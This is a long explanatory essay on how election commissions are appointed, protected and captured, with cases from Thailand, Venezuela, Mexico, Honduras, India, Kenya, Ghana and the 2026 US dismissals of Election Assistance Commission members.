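Thailand's Election Commission has nearly every legal protection that reformers recommend. The constitution guarantees its independence, it manages its own budget, and its members are non-partisan experts who serve single seven-year terms and are hard to remove. Desatova and Alexander (2021) argue in *Election commissions and non-democratic outcomes* that these protections helped the army, the monarchy and senior officials, who did not depend on votes and were the main threat to Thai elections. The protections kept the commission out of politicians' control, but these groups could still influence it.

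Thailand's old elite gained control of the election commission through the committee that selects its members. Politicians and members of the public had a large say in choosing the first commission in 1997. Thaksin Shinawatra, a businessman who kept winning elections, then became prime minister and alarmed the elite. The army overthrew him in 2006 and picked the next commission, and a constitution written under the military in 2007 gave judges more power over later choices. The army seized power again in 2014. Its 2017 constitution reserved eight places on the selection committee for representatives of the public, but judges chose those representatives.

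The seven election commissioners who took office in Thailand in 2018 had no relevant election experience and 150 days to organise a vote under a complicated new system. In February 2019 they accepted the king's older sister as the Thai Raksa Chart party's candidate for prime minister. Hours later the king called her candidacy inappropriate. The commissioners then rejected her and, without the usual inquiry, asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the party. The court did so 17 days before the election, when Thais abroad had already begun to vote.

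On election night in March 2019, Thailand's election commission stopped announcing results with 95 percent of the votes counted. It took six weeks to release the full results, and in that time it decided how to allocate party-list seats. Most people had expected a party to need about 70,000 votes for one of these seats, but the commission chose a formula that gave seats to 11 tiny parties, one of which had only 33,754 votes. These parties soon backed the junta's leader, General Prayuth Chan-o-cha, who became prime minister at the head of a 19-party coalition, with the help of 250 senators whom the junta had appointed.

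More than 800,000 people signed a petition to impeach the commissioners, who sued some of the protesters for defamation. The commission also had legal arguments, since the law on seats was ambiguous and the Constitutional Court upheld it. When parties complained that the junta had increased welfare payments before the vote, the commission answered that this was government policy, not vote-buying.

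Desatova and Alexander even suggest that formal independence made things worse. This is convincing for the years when Thaksin's allies governed, because they could have restrained a commission that answered to ministers. It is less convincing for 2019, when the junta was the government and would have controlled a ministry just as easily. Desatova and Alexander accept that the commissioners might have behaved the same way under direct control. The commission has continued to seek the dissolution of parties since 2019, and in 2024 the Constitutional Court granted its request to dissolve Move Forward, which won the most seats in the 2023 election.

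### Telling capture from incompetence and from sore losers

Many problems in the Thai election came from ordinary incompetence. Ballots for voters abroad arrived late, some voting documents listed the wrong candidates, and in one northeastern district about 8,000 people queued in the heat for up to three hours after officials moved the polling place that morning. These failures hurt voters on all sides. A member of an independent monitoring network told Desatova and Alexander that the new commissioners wanted to do the job but could not. The commission in 2014 was capable but did not want to hold an election that Thaksin's sister was likely to win.

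Honest mistakes should help each side about equally often. If a commission makes ten mistakes, each as likely to help the government as the opposition, the chance that all ten help the government is about one in a thousand. But this calculation works only with a full list of mistakes. If an honest commission made 40, about 20 would still help the government, and a losing opposition could cite ten of those as proof of bias. Researchers therefore need to collect all the rulings, including those nobody complained about.

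Better evidence comes from similar cases that the commission treated differently. Future Forward, an anti-junta party with more than six million voters, had borrowed 191 million baht (about $5.9 million) from its leader. The commission called this an illegal donation and asked the court to dissolve the party, although the law did not mention loans. Another 31 parties had taken loans, including one in Prayuth's coalition, and the commission ruled those legal. The size of Future Forward's loan might have justified a closer look, but not a different reading of the law. The commission also investigated whether Thaksin was improperly directing his party from exile, but not whether the junta was directing its own party.

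Timing also matters, because a commission that announces its seat formula before the vote cannot be sure which parties the formula will help. The Thai commission stayed silent while experts debated the formulas in public, and chose one after it knew how each party had done.

The most useful evidence is often a record that outsiders can check. In Kenya's 2022 presidential election, four of the seven commissioners disowned the result and the losing candidate alleged fraud. But the commission had posted the result forms from every polling station online, so anyone could add up the votes. The accusation failed after the Supreme Court found no significant difference between the online forms and the paper originals. In Venezuela, the electoral council would not release the same kind of record, while the opposition published its copies.

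Secrecy alone is a weaker sign of a government takeover than a commission's repeated refusal to correct a mistake after someone has shown it the evidence. An incompetent official usually has no reason to protect the error. Georgia's commission released audits of its new voting devices only after election day, which may have been a cover-up or just poor judgement. The manual count gave parties another way to check the machines.

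Changing an election commission's rules without broad support is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether the commission is biased. Georgia and Britain both passed amendments this way. Observers later reported that Georgia's commission mishandled complaints, but they did not report this of Britain's. Laws and appointments show who could control a commission, but finding out whether anyone does requires examining its decisions.

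### When the governing party loses anyway

In December 2015, a year after Venezuela's Supreme Court had appointed members to the electoral council, the government lost the parliamentary election. The opposition won about 56 percent of the vote and 112 of the 167 seats, exactly enough for a two-thirds majority. The council announced the result that night, and Maduro accepted it.

The government lost the 2015 election even though it had the same four-to-one majority on the council that critics had complained about, so control of a commission does not guarantee victory. In both 2015 and 2024, a false result was easy to expose, because the opposition had a large lead and its witnesses had copies of the machines' tally sheets. Yet the council announced a false result in 2024, when the lead was even larger. The most important difference is probably that Maduro's own office was at stake in 2024,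 whereas in 2015 he would keep the presidency, the army and the courts whatever happened.

The defeat also does not show that the council was impartial. Within weeks, the Supreme Court suspended three newly elected opposition members, so the opposition lost its two-thirds majority and the power to choose new council members. In October 2016 the council halted the opposition's campaign for a referendum to remove Maduro, citing court rulings about fraudulent signatures. Polls suggested that he would have lost.

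The army picked the members of Thailand's election commission in 2006, and they oversaw fairly clean elections in 2007 and 2011. Thaksin's allies won in 2007, but the commission then brought the case that let the courts dissolve the winning party, which cleared the way for a government that the old elite favoured. Thaksin's allies defeated that government in 2011. Researchers who look only at whether the count was honest and the loser left office would rate both elections well and miss what the commission did between them.

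## Who should choose the commissioners?

The safest appointment rules stop any one side from filling most of the seats, even when the parties cannot agree on anyone. Reformers focus more on whether commissioners should be neutral experts or party nominees. The evidence slightly favours experts, who did best in Hartlyn and colleagues' study of Latin America, though the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. Either kind of commission can fail if the government controls who is appointed.

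### Keep the parties out, or let them all in

A commission can aim for neutrality by excluding everyone with a party interest or by including all the main rivals. Nigeria's constitution, as Joseph describes it, disqualifies party members from the electoral commission. After 1989, many countries in Central and Eastern Europe included the rival parties instead. The communist secret police had recruited so many informers that hardly anyone was trusted to be independent, so the parties sat on the commissions and watched each other, which Joseph calls "mutual policing".

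Tarouco (2014), in *The Role of Political Parties in Electoral Governance*, sets out the usual case for excluding parties from running elections. Handing elections to non-partisans, which political scientists call "delegation", should prevent stalemates between parties, keep people with a stake in the result out of the decisions, and make it harder to favour allies or hinder opponents. On this view, leaving parties in charge creates an opening for fraud. Batista (2024), in *When Electoral Integrity is at Risk*, lists delegation separately from independence, because a commission of party nominees may be entirely free of the government.

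Excluding the parties from the commission is difficult because somebody has to certify who is neutral. In a polarised country, people will infer a commissioner's loyalties from old friends, home region or first language. Joseph notes that some countries therefore seat the parties openly, so that everyone at least knows which side each member is on.

Inclusion has problems too. A board split evenly between government and opposition can deadlock, and Joseph recommends an odd number of members. That prevents tied votes, but one side may hold the extra seat, and a member can still refuse to attend. Mutual policing protects only the parties that have seats. If the established parties all want to keep a newcomer off the ballot, none of their nominees has a reason to object. A country with a single chief electoral officer, like Canada, cannot balance the office between parties and has to find one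 person whom all sides will accept.

### How Mexico's councillors voted

Excluding party members seemed to work at Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute. After the 1996 reform, nine councillors with no party membership ran the institute, and the ruling party lost its majority in Congress in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Estévez and colleagues checked whether these councillors behaved like neutral experts by analysing their recorded votes from October 1996 to July 2006, a period that covers two councils.

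They estimated each councillor's position on a single line from the pattern of votes, so that people who often vote together end up close together. In the standard version of this method, the chance that a councillor votes yes on an item is

P(yes) = Φ(bx − a)

where x is the councillor's position, a and b describe the item, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Unanimous votes say nothing about who stands where, so the estimates depend on the contested ones. Estévez and colleagues expected those to be a minority, because election law settles much of the council's routine work and the councillors can keep some divisive items off the agenda.

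Councillors' voting patterns matched their party sponsors, both in the celebrated council of 1996 and in the distrusted one that replaced it in 2003. Every councillor had a sponsor because of how the lower house chose them. The law required a two-thirds vote, and the parties had added informal rules under which no party could name a majority, each party in the deal proposed candidates roughly in proportion to its seats, and each could veto the others' candidates. The veto kept out open partisans, but a party could still pick someone who already agreed with it.

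Parties could also pressure councillors after their appointment. The parties had seats on the council with a right to speak but not to vote, and they could file complaints and appeals, threaten councillors with impeachment, or help their later careers. The votes alone do not show whether councillors were responding to this pressure or were chosen because they already agreed with the party. This matters for reform because a ban on taking political jobs after leaving the council would help if councillors were voting to please their sponsors, but would change little if they were voting according to their own views.

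Estévez and colleagues argue that biased councillors can form an impartial council as long as every major party has some, a point they repeat in *Preferencias en regulación electoral* (2012). In their view, the problem in 2003 was that the left-wing PRD had none.

| Party | Deputies, 1996 | Councillors sponsored, 1996 | Deputies, 2003 | Councillors sponsored, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRI | 60% | 3 | 45% | 4 |
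| PAN | 24% | 2 | 30% | 4 |
| PRD | 13% | 3 | 19% | 0 |
| Labour Party (PT) | 2% | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Greens | – | 0 | 3% | 1 |

In 2003, the PRD demanded the council's presidency and then broke off the talks, and the other parties went ahead without it. The PRI and the PAN together had 75 percent of the deputies, so they could meet the two-thirds requirement without the PRD. They could have done the same in 1996, when they had 84 percent, but the PRD got three seats that year because the other parties wanted its consent.

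The PRD accused the new council of partisanship from the start and refused to accept its defeat in the 2006 presidential election. This sequence fits the argument, but the closeness of the result is a simpler possible explanation. In 2000 the PRD's candidate came a distant third and had little to dispute, whereas in 2006 the party lost by about half a percentage point, a margin at which Chernykh and Svolik would expect trouble anyway. Mexico had only one election that close in the period, so it is impossible to tell from Mexico alone which cause mattered more.

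### Honduras: a council divided among three parties

Honduras also gave rival parties seats on its electoral commission, and in 2025 they nearly brought the election to a halt. After a disputed presidential election in 2017, the country replaced its electoral tribunal with a National Electoral Council, whose three members Congress elects by a two-thirds vote. In practice, the three largest parties each took one seat: the governing left-wing Libre, the conservative National Party and the Liberals.

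The members spent much of 2025 fighting each other. In July, Libre's councillor stayed away from meetings, which delayed the contract for the system that transmits preliminary results. In October the attorney general, an ally of the government, released recordings in which the National Party's councillor supposedly plotted to manipulate the election. The councillor said the recordings were fabricated.

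The National Party's Nasry Asfura and the Liberals' Salvador Nasralla almost tied in the vote on 30 November. The results website failed repeatedly, and the council then had to review nearly 2,800 tally sheets with inconsistencies while party supporters protested outside. It declared Asfura the winner on 24 December, by less than one percentage point. Libre's councillor called the result an electoral coup, and Nasralla alleged fraud.

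Because the council has only three members, each the sole representative of a party, one absence is enough to disrupt its work. A larger council could have managed without one member, and a few non-partisan seats would have given it members whose statements were not automatically taken as a party's. But the design also limited the power of the governing party, Libre, which finished third. With one vote out of three, Libre could delay the declaration but not prevent it. The Liberals' nominee on the council joined in declaring Asfura the winner over her own party's candidate. If the governing party had held a majority on the council, the same close result could have ended much worse.

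### The main methods of appointment

Whether a country wants experts or rivals, someone has to choose them. Most countries use one of the methods below or a combination.

| Who chooses | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | India until 2023 | Quick, with no deadlock | A contestant picks the people who run the contest |
| A legislative supermajority | Mexico | Usually forces a deal with another party | Stops working when one bloc has enough seats |
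| The parties | Mozambique, for 10 of 17 members | Rivals see everything | Newcomers have no seat, and quarrels can stop the work |
| The judiciary, from its own ranks | Costa Rica | Keeps ministers out | Gives politicians another reason to control the courts |
| A selection panel | South Africa | Screens candidates before politicians vote | Depends on who sits on the panel |
| Several branches of the state | South Korea | No single institution fills a majority | Fails if one party controls several branches |

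Executive appointment is less dangerous where ministers have rarely abused it. The Dutch interior ministry appoints the Electoral Council with little complaint, whereas Tunisia's president used the same power to replace a commission that had criticised him. Canada's House of Commons appoints the chief electoral officer by an ordinary resolution, so a majority government could in principle choose alone. The Netherlands and Canada rely mostly on custom to prevent abuse, so a country that copied their laws would not gain the same protection.

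Judges seem suitable because they already have a reputation for impartiality to protect. Egypt's ten-member commission consists of judges, as do several in Latin America. Joseph warns that where the courts are weak, appointing judges gives a party or president more reason to corrupt the courts. Moving to the commission also does not make a judge independent of a president to whom they owe their career.

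In South Korea, the president appoints three of the nine commissioners, the National Assembly selects three and the chief justice nominates three. The president therefore needs at least two more votes for a majority, which may not be hard to find if the president's party also dominates the assembly. The president also appoints the chief justice, with the assembly's consent. Dividing the appointments therefore protects the commission from government control only to the extent that the three institutions are independent of each other.

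In South Africa, the head of the Constitutional Court chairs a panel with representatives of the human rights and gender equality commissions and the Public Protector, an ombudsman. The panel interviews candidates and draws up a list from which the National Assembly recommends commissioners to the president. *The CEC and Other Election Commissioners Bill, 2023*, a brief by the Indian research group PRS (Vipra and Purewal, 2023), adds that one of the five commissioners must be a judge and that none may have a high party-political profile. Panels like this work well when they draw on institutions whose members the government did not choose. Thailand's selection committee limited politicians' influence but gave control to the army's allies.

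### India's dispute over one seat on a panel

India's constitution left the choice of election commissioners to the president, who acts on the prime minister's advice, until parliament passed a law on the subject. Parliament passed no such law for more than seven decades, so governments appointed the chief election commissioner and, later, two other commissioners as they liked.

In *Anoop Baranwal v Union of India*, five judges of the Supreme Court ruled on 2 March 2023 that the executive should not choose election commissioners alone. Until parliament legislated, the president was to follow the recommendation of a panel made up of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition in the lower house and the chief justice of India. The government introduced a bill that August, and by the end of the year parliament had passed an act that replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister chosen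 by the prime minister.

If the minister votes with the prime minister and two of the three votes are enough, changing one seat gives the prime minister control over who is chosen.

| Panel | Votes the government can count on | Can it choose alone? | Can the opposition leader block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's panel, 2023 | 1 of 3 | No | Only with the chief justice |
| Panel under the 2023 act | 2 of 3 | Yes | No |
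| The same panel with no opposition leader | 2 of 2 | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical panel that must be unanimous | 2 of 3 | No | Yes |

The situation in the third row could occur. Under the act, a vacancy on the panel does not invalidate an appointment, and Vipra and Purewal point out that only the opposition leader's place is likely to be vacant. That happens when the lower house has been dissolved, just before a general election.

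The preliminary steps do not restrain the government much either. A search committee of the law minister, who chairs it, and two senior civil servants lists five candidates, but the panel may choose someone else. Candidates must hold or have held a rank equal to secretary, the top grade of the civil service. This requirement guarantees administrative experience but also limits the field to people whose careers depended on governments.

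The government's position has some support. The constitution leaves the appointment process to parliament, and the court had called its own panel temporary. Panels with a similar government majority choose the heads of some other Indian watchdogs. Not all earlier reform proposals included a judge. In 2002, a national commission suggested a panel of the prime minister, the opposition leaders of both houses, the speaker of the lower house and the deputy chairman of the upper. The last two usually come from the governing side, so the government would normally have had a three-to-two majority. Governments chose commissioners alone for decades, whereas the act at least lets the opposition leader see the names and object in public. Rahul Gandhi did so in February 2025, dissenting in writing when the panel chose Gyanesh Kumar as chief election commissioner.

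Several petitioners asked the Supreme Court to strike down the act. The court refused to suspend it in 2024 and began full hearings before two judges in May 2026. According to Justice Datta's opinion in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (2026), the attorney general first defended the act on its merits. Partway through, he argued that the case raised a constitutional question so substantial that only a bench of at least five judges could decide it. The petitioners objected that the government had not raised this at the start.

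The two judges split on that point on 23 September 2026, not on whether the act is valid. Datta thought the 2023 ruling had already settled the principles and the court only had to apply them. He agreed that the chief justice's seat had been temporary, but gave a provisional view against the act because a minister "cannot be expected to defy his own nominator and risk his continuation" (IANS, *CEC, ECs appointment law*, 2026). The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026) reports that he also applied a "perception test", which requires the commission to look independent as well as be independent. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma answered that no earlier judgment had decided whether parliament may leave a neutral person off the panel, and that two judges had no power to decide it now.

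Both judges thought that sending the disagreement to a third judge or a slightly larger bench would only waste time, so they passed the case to the chief justice. In November the chief justice declined to schedule a separate hearing on a request to withdraw the split verdict, and left that request to the larger bench (Deccan Chronicle, *Constitution Bench To Hear CEC Law Plea*, 2026). The court has since named five judges, led by Justice M.M. Sundresh, who are due to hear the case on 8 December 2026 (Choudhury, *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench*). The act remains in force until they rule.

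A government majority on the panel does not guarantee obedient commissioners. *Free and Fair* (Varma, 2026), a column critical of the 2023 act, cites a newspaper investigation which found that India's two other election commissioners had objected 14 times in ten months to decisions by the chief, including over a contested revision of the voter rolls. The panel chose all three men under that act. The objections suggest that at least some of them use their own judgement, but also that the chief kept making decisions his colleagues disliked, even though the three have equal votes.

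### When a two-thirds rule stops working

The usual way to stop a government from choosing commissioners alone is to require a supermajority. In a 300-seat parliament where an appointment needs 200 votes, a governing side with 160 seats must find 40 more votes, and one with 190 must find ten. The rule does not restrain a governing side with 200 seats or more.

Even below that point, the governing side can seek votes from whichever party is easiest to win over. If the main opposition party has 100 seats and a small party has 40, a government with 160 can make a deal with the small party and ignore the larger one. A party can block an appointment by itself only if the others together fall short of the threshold. The PRD's 19 percent in 2003 would have given it a veto only under a rule that required more than 81 percent. Such a rule would also have given a veto to any other party of that size,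 and might have made appointments almost impossible.

Mexico's two-thirds requirement no longer forces the governing coalition to seek opposition votes when choosing commissioners. The coalition, led by President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, Morena, won about 54 percent of the vote for the lower house in 2024 and received almost three-quarters of the seats. On 21 April 2026 the house installed three councillors at the National Electoral Institute, the successor to the Federal Electoral Institute, by 334 votes to 127. The Rio Times' *Mexico's Electoral Council Gets Three New Members* (2026) reports that the PAN, the PRI and a third opposition party, Movimiento Ciudadano, all voted against. The new members will serve until 2035, long after the term of the parliament that chose them ends.

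One of the three, Arturo Chávez López, had advised Sheinbaum for years when she governed a Mexico City district and then the whole city, and he had never worked in election administration. Morena's leader in the house replied that Chávez had scored 99 out of 100 on the entrance examination. That score is good evidence that he knows the subject, but an examination can't measure loyalty. The other two came from state electoral bodies, and one was already running an institute in Puebla. According to the Rio Times, a majority of the eleven councillors have professional ties to the governing coalition. Their votes on the council during the 2027 midterm elections will be better evidence of bias than their CVs, and researchers could analyse those votes with the method Estévez and colleagues used on the earlier councils.

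### Who gains from deadlock

A higher threshold makes it more likely that no candidate gets enough votes and the default rule applies. The default rule also shapes the bargaining from the start, because each side compares any compromise with what it would get by refusing.

Suppose a seat is vacant and each side values its own loyalist at 100 points, a neutral expert at 60 and the other side's loyalist at 0. These figures are invented. Suppose also that each side values a lottery at its average result. Both sides will accept the expert only if each expects less than 60 points from the default that applies when they can't agree.

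| If the sides do not agree | Worth to the government | Worth to the opposition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's majority fills the seat for a full term | 100 | 0 | Government's loyalist |
| The government's majority fills it for six months, then everyone tries again | 40 | 20 | Neutral expert |
| The sitting member, a government loyalist, stays on | 100 | 0 | Government's loyalist |
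| Lottery among equal numbers of loyalists from each side | 50 | 50 | Neutral expert |
| Lottery among four government loyalists and one from the opposition | 80 | 20 | Lottery |
| The seat stays empty, and no election is near | 70 | 10 | Empty seat |
| The seat stays empty, and both sides need an election soon | 10 | 10 | Neutral expert |

In the rows where the two sides agree on the expert, both dislike the default. Georgia's six-month appointments of 2021 followed this logic. The value of a default can also change, as it did in Venezuela when the government's allies came to control the court that filled the seats. Leaving sitting members in place until someone replaces them favours whoever appointed them, though it sounds neutral.

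Mexico filled four seats on its electoral institute by lottery in 2023, when the parties could not agree on the appointments and Morena and its allies did not yet have two-thirds of the lower house. Officials drew the names from a box, using a shortlist that a technical committee had prepared for each seat. Mexico News Daily reported that the draw made Guadalupe Taddei president of the institute, and that the PAN had earlier accused her of favouring Morena while she ran elections in the state of Sonora, which she denied. A lottery keeps parties from bargaining over the final choice, but a party that can fill the shortlist with its allies no longer needs to win the vote.

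A reserve list is a simpler kind of default. When Mexico's deputies chose the 1996 council, they also approved a ranked list of substitutes. Two councillors resigned in late 2000, and their replacements came from that list, so no party could reopen the original deal or benefit from a delay. This works for unexpected vacancies, but not when a whole council's terms end.

Seats can stay empty when there is no default for filling them. Mexico's national council needs eight of its eleven votes to appoint members of the state electoral bodies. Particle.news' *INE Stalemate Leaves 16 OPLE Seats Vacant After Selection Vote* reports that the council filled 28 of 44 posts ahead of the 2027 elections and left 16 vacant.

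Kenya went without any election commissioners for more than two years. The four who had disowned the 2022 presidential result resigned or lost their posts within months, and the terms of the chair and the other two ended in January 2023. The law provided for a panel to select their successors, but not for what should happen if politicians could not agree on the panel. President William Ruto's government began to form one in early 2023, and the opposition objected that he was choosing the people who would oversee his re-election bid. The two sides opened talks, which stopped the recruitment. A law enlarging the panel followed in July 2024, but a dispute then arose over who could nominate members for the opposition. The new commissioners took office only in July 2025, after a court challenge to their appointment.

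The commission's staff kept working, but without commissioners they could not hold by-elections or redraw constituency boundaries, and the constitutional deadline for new boundaries passed in 2024. The constituency of Banissa, whose member of parliament died in March 2023, had no representative until a by-election in November 2025. The delay hurt those voters more than it hurt either political camp, since the next general election was not due until 2027. The government and the opposition both needed a commission as that election approached, which may be why they settled. A law could have put pressure on them sooner by requiring the search to start before the old terms ended and letting an outside body, such as the judicial service commission, name any panel members still missing after a fixed date.

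## Do secure terms, protected budgets and constitutional status keep a commission independent?

Legal protections delay a government takeover of the commission more reliably than they prevent one. To install its own people, a government has to wait for seats to fall vacant, find grounds for a dismissal or gather the votes to change the law, and it may lose office in the meantime. But most protections block only one kind of pressure. A government that cannot dismiss commissioners may still be able to cut their budget, and one with enough votes to amend the constitution can change any of these protections.

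### Long terms that end at different dates

Commissioners who hope for a second term have a reason to please whoever grants it. A single long term removes that reason, though commissioners may still hope for a government job afterwards, and the commission loses its experienced members sooner. A term longer than a parliament's also means that a commissioner will often outlast the majority that made the appointment, which protects bad appointments as well as good ones.

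Staggered terms stop a new government from filling every seat at once. Suppose a commission has n seats, each term lasts T years, and the terms end at regular intervals. Then n/T seats fall vacant each year, and a government in office for L years fills about

nL / T

seats, up to the full n. With nine seats and nine-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so a government has a majority of five after five years. With six-year terms it has one after about 3.3 years.

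| Length of term (nine seats) | Years until a government has filled five seats | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.2 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 years | 3.3 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 years | 5.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 years | 8.3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Commissioners' staggered terms would have to be longer than 14.4 years to prevent a government that lasts eight years from appointing a majority. Few countries would accept terms that long. Staggering therefore works best where governments change often, which is also where capture is less of a threat.

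The formula also assumes that seats fall vacant one at a time, but they often fall vacant in batches. Tunisia's 2014 constitution required three of the commission's nine seats to be renewed every two years. A parliamentary majority that took office just before a renewal could have filled six seats in little more than two years, while one that took office just after it would have needed almost four.

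Mexico's National Electoral Institute has eleven councillors with staggered nine-year terms. Morena became the largest party in the lower house in 2018, and the house filled four council seats in 2020, four in 2023 and three in April 2026. All eleven therefore changed hands in under eight years, rather than the roughly nine the formula predicts. The councillors chosen in 2020 had broad support across the parties, and a lottery picked those chosen in 2023. Only the last three joined after Morena's coalition had won enough house seats to choose councillors alone. If the terms had not been staggered and all eleven had ended in 2026, the coalition could have filled the whole council.

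Staggered terms slow a reforming government as much as an abusive one, which is a drawback when a country is recovering from capture. They also don't protect against vacancies that a government creates by dismissing commissioners.

### Who decides on a dismissal

For-cause protection limits dismissal to listed reasons such as neglect or misconduct. It offers little protection if the government also decides whether those reasons apply, so stronger versions give that decision to a court, a tribunal or a large parliamentary majority.

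In India, removing the chief election commissioner takes a two-thirds vote in each house of parliament for proven misbehaviour or incapacity, the same procedure as for a Supreme Court judge. The other two commissioners have weaker protection, because the government can dismiss them if the chief recommends it.

In South Africa, a court decides first whether an electoral commissioner should be removed. In 2014, several opposition parties complained about how the commission's chair, Pansy Tlakula, had handled the lease of the commission's headquarters. The Electoral Court found misconduct and recommended her removal. The National Assembly would still have had to vote on it, but she resigned first. Because the ruling party had not started the case, it was hard to portray as a purge.

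Ghana's dismissals in 2018 are harder to judge. The constitution protects the commission's chair like a senior judge, and the chair serves until retirement age, so a new president normally inherits the previous president's choice. Anyone may petition for the chair's removal. The president passes the petition to the chief justice, and if the chief justice finds a case to answer, a committee of three judges and two people who are not lawyers investigates in private. The president must follow the committee's recommendation.

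In 2017, some staff of Ghana's electoral commission petitioned against its chair, Charlotte Osei. President John Mahama had appointed her in 2015, before he lost power to Nana Akufo-Addo. A committee found that Osei and her two deputies had broken procurement rules and recommended removing all three. Akufo-Addo dismissed them in June 2018 and appointed replacements. Osei had denied wrongdoing, and Mahama's party saw the affair as an attempt to take over the commission.

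The procedure worked as the constitution intended, and a commission that breaks procurement rules should face consequences. But even if every charge was true, the dismissals let the president fill three posts at the top of the body that would run his re-election. A country could remove this incentive to dismiss commissioners by having someone outside the government choose their successors.

Later elections do not show whether the new commission was biased. In 2020 it declared Akufo-Addo the winner of a fairly close race, and the Supreme Court rejected the opposition's challenge. In 2024 it declared Mahama the winner, but he led by about 15 percentage points and his opponent had already conceded. Mahama removed the chief justice in September 2025 under the same article of the constitution. The commissioners' protection depends partly on how secure the chief justice is, because the chief justice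 decides whether a petition against a commissioner can go ahead.

### The end of for-cause protection in most American agencies

A case in the United States tested whether the law can protect commissioners from being dismissed without cause. It concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business rather than elections. The FTC's five members serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

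In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six justices to three held that this protection was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts argued as follows:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one president.
2. No president can carry out the laws alone, so the work falls to subordinate officers.
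3. The president can answer to voters for those officers only if he can dismiss them.
4. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will.

Roberts added that concentrating this power helps voters, because they know whom to blame when an agency acts badly.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the other protections depend on protection against dismissal. A president can evade a rule that both parties must have seats by dismissing everyone from the other party. He can also end a seven-year term at any time, or dismiss enough commissioners to leave only one. By the same logic, staggered terms work as intended only if commissioners can stay until their terms end.

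The ruling did not fully define executive power, and it left room for removal protections at bodies that have none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that second ruling as narrow, since it faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case.

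### The Election Assistance Commission

Ten days after the ruling, the White House left the Election Assistance Commission without commissioners. The commission is not an EMB in the sense used here, because it performs none of the five essential tasks. Congress created it in 2002 to help states after the troubled election of 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), it distributes federal grants, certifies voting machines and writes voluntary guidelines for them, provides research and training, and maintains the national mail-in form for voter registration. It can issue binding rules only on that form and on its reports to Congress about voter registration.

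Just Security's *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* stresses that state and local officials in more than 10,000 jurisdictions run the elections. Still, the commission has influence despite its "voluntary" role. *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026) reports that most states now require federal certification before they adopt a voting machine.

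The U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title gives the Election Assistance Commission's four members four-year terms, renewable once. Two of the first members received two-year terms to stagger the seats. Members whose terms expire stay on until a successor takes office. Two of the commissioners who left in July, the Democrat Thomas Hicks and the Republican Christy McCormick, had served since 2015, longer than two full terms. Letting members stay on kept the commission working when politicians were slow to appoint anyone, but it also undid the staggering.

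The section on membership contains no for-cause protection for *Slaughter* to strike down. Before that ruling, dismissed commissioners could have relied on *Humphrey's Executor* and on a 1958 decision that protected members of a claims commission whose statute also lacked one. They might still argue that paying grants and writing voluntary guidelines is not executive power, but their power to write binding rules, though narrow, weakens that argument.

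Donald Palmer, a Republican, had resigned at the end of April 2026. On 9 July the White House dismissed Hicks and the other Democrat, Benjamin Hovland, by email, and let McCormick resign. It said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, and cited *Slaughter*.

Barrow (2026) reports in *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* that the White House gave no more specific reason. But the commission had declined Trump's demand, made in a March 2025 executive order, to require proof of citizenship on the registration form. A federal judge had blocked that order because the Constitution gives authority over elections to Congress and the states. Turley (2026) says in *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* that the commissioners lost their jobs for failing to adopt policies on voter identification and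 security.

The argument for the dismissals is that voters elected a president who promised to tighten election security, and four unelected commissioners should not obstruct him. Leading Democrats on the congressional committees that oversee elections said Trump was dismantling an independent safeguard a few months before the midterm elections. Johnson and Balas (2026), in *Trump's Firing of Election Commissioners Illustrates America's Crisis of Election Governance*, called the firings a dangerous attack on an independent body but conceded that its even split between Democrats and Republicans sometimes leads to deadlock.

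Roberts's argument from accountability is weaker for elections than for business regulation. Eisler's objection to ministers directing the British Electoral Commission also applies to presidents, because voters can hold them to account only through a fair election. But the objection has limited force for the Election Assistance Commission, because it does not run elections.

### Why empty seats did not give the president control

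The law requires at least three votes for official action, so the dismissals did not let Trump make policy through the commission. Even if he had dismissed only the Democrats, the two remaining Republicans could not have taken official action on their own. Without any commissioners, the agency cannot lawfully change the registration form, so the dismissals made the proof-of-citizenship rule harder to adopt through it.

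New appointments could change this. No more than two members are supposed to come from one party, so the third vote has to come from someone outside the president's party. But the rule restricts only party affiliation, so the president could nominate a sympathetic independent, or a Democrat who agrees with him, if the Senate would confirm that person. Congressional leaders recommend candidates for their own party's seats, but the law does not require the president to accept them.

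The three-vote rule therefore still protects the commission after *Slaughter*, because it limits what commissioners can do, not whom the president may dismiss. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the options still open to Congress for other agencies. But when vacancies leave the commission with fewer than three members, whatever the cause, its policy work stops. This also happened from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019, delaying updates to the voting machine guidelines and the approval of testing laboratories. The Institute for Responsive Government's *Response and Analysis to Election Assistance Commissioners' Removal* (2026) describes the rule as both a safeguard for bipartisanship and a source of gridlock.

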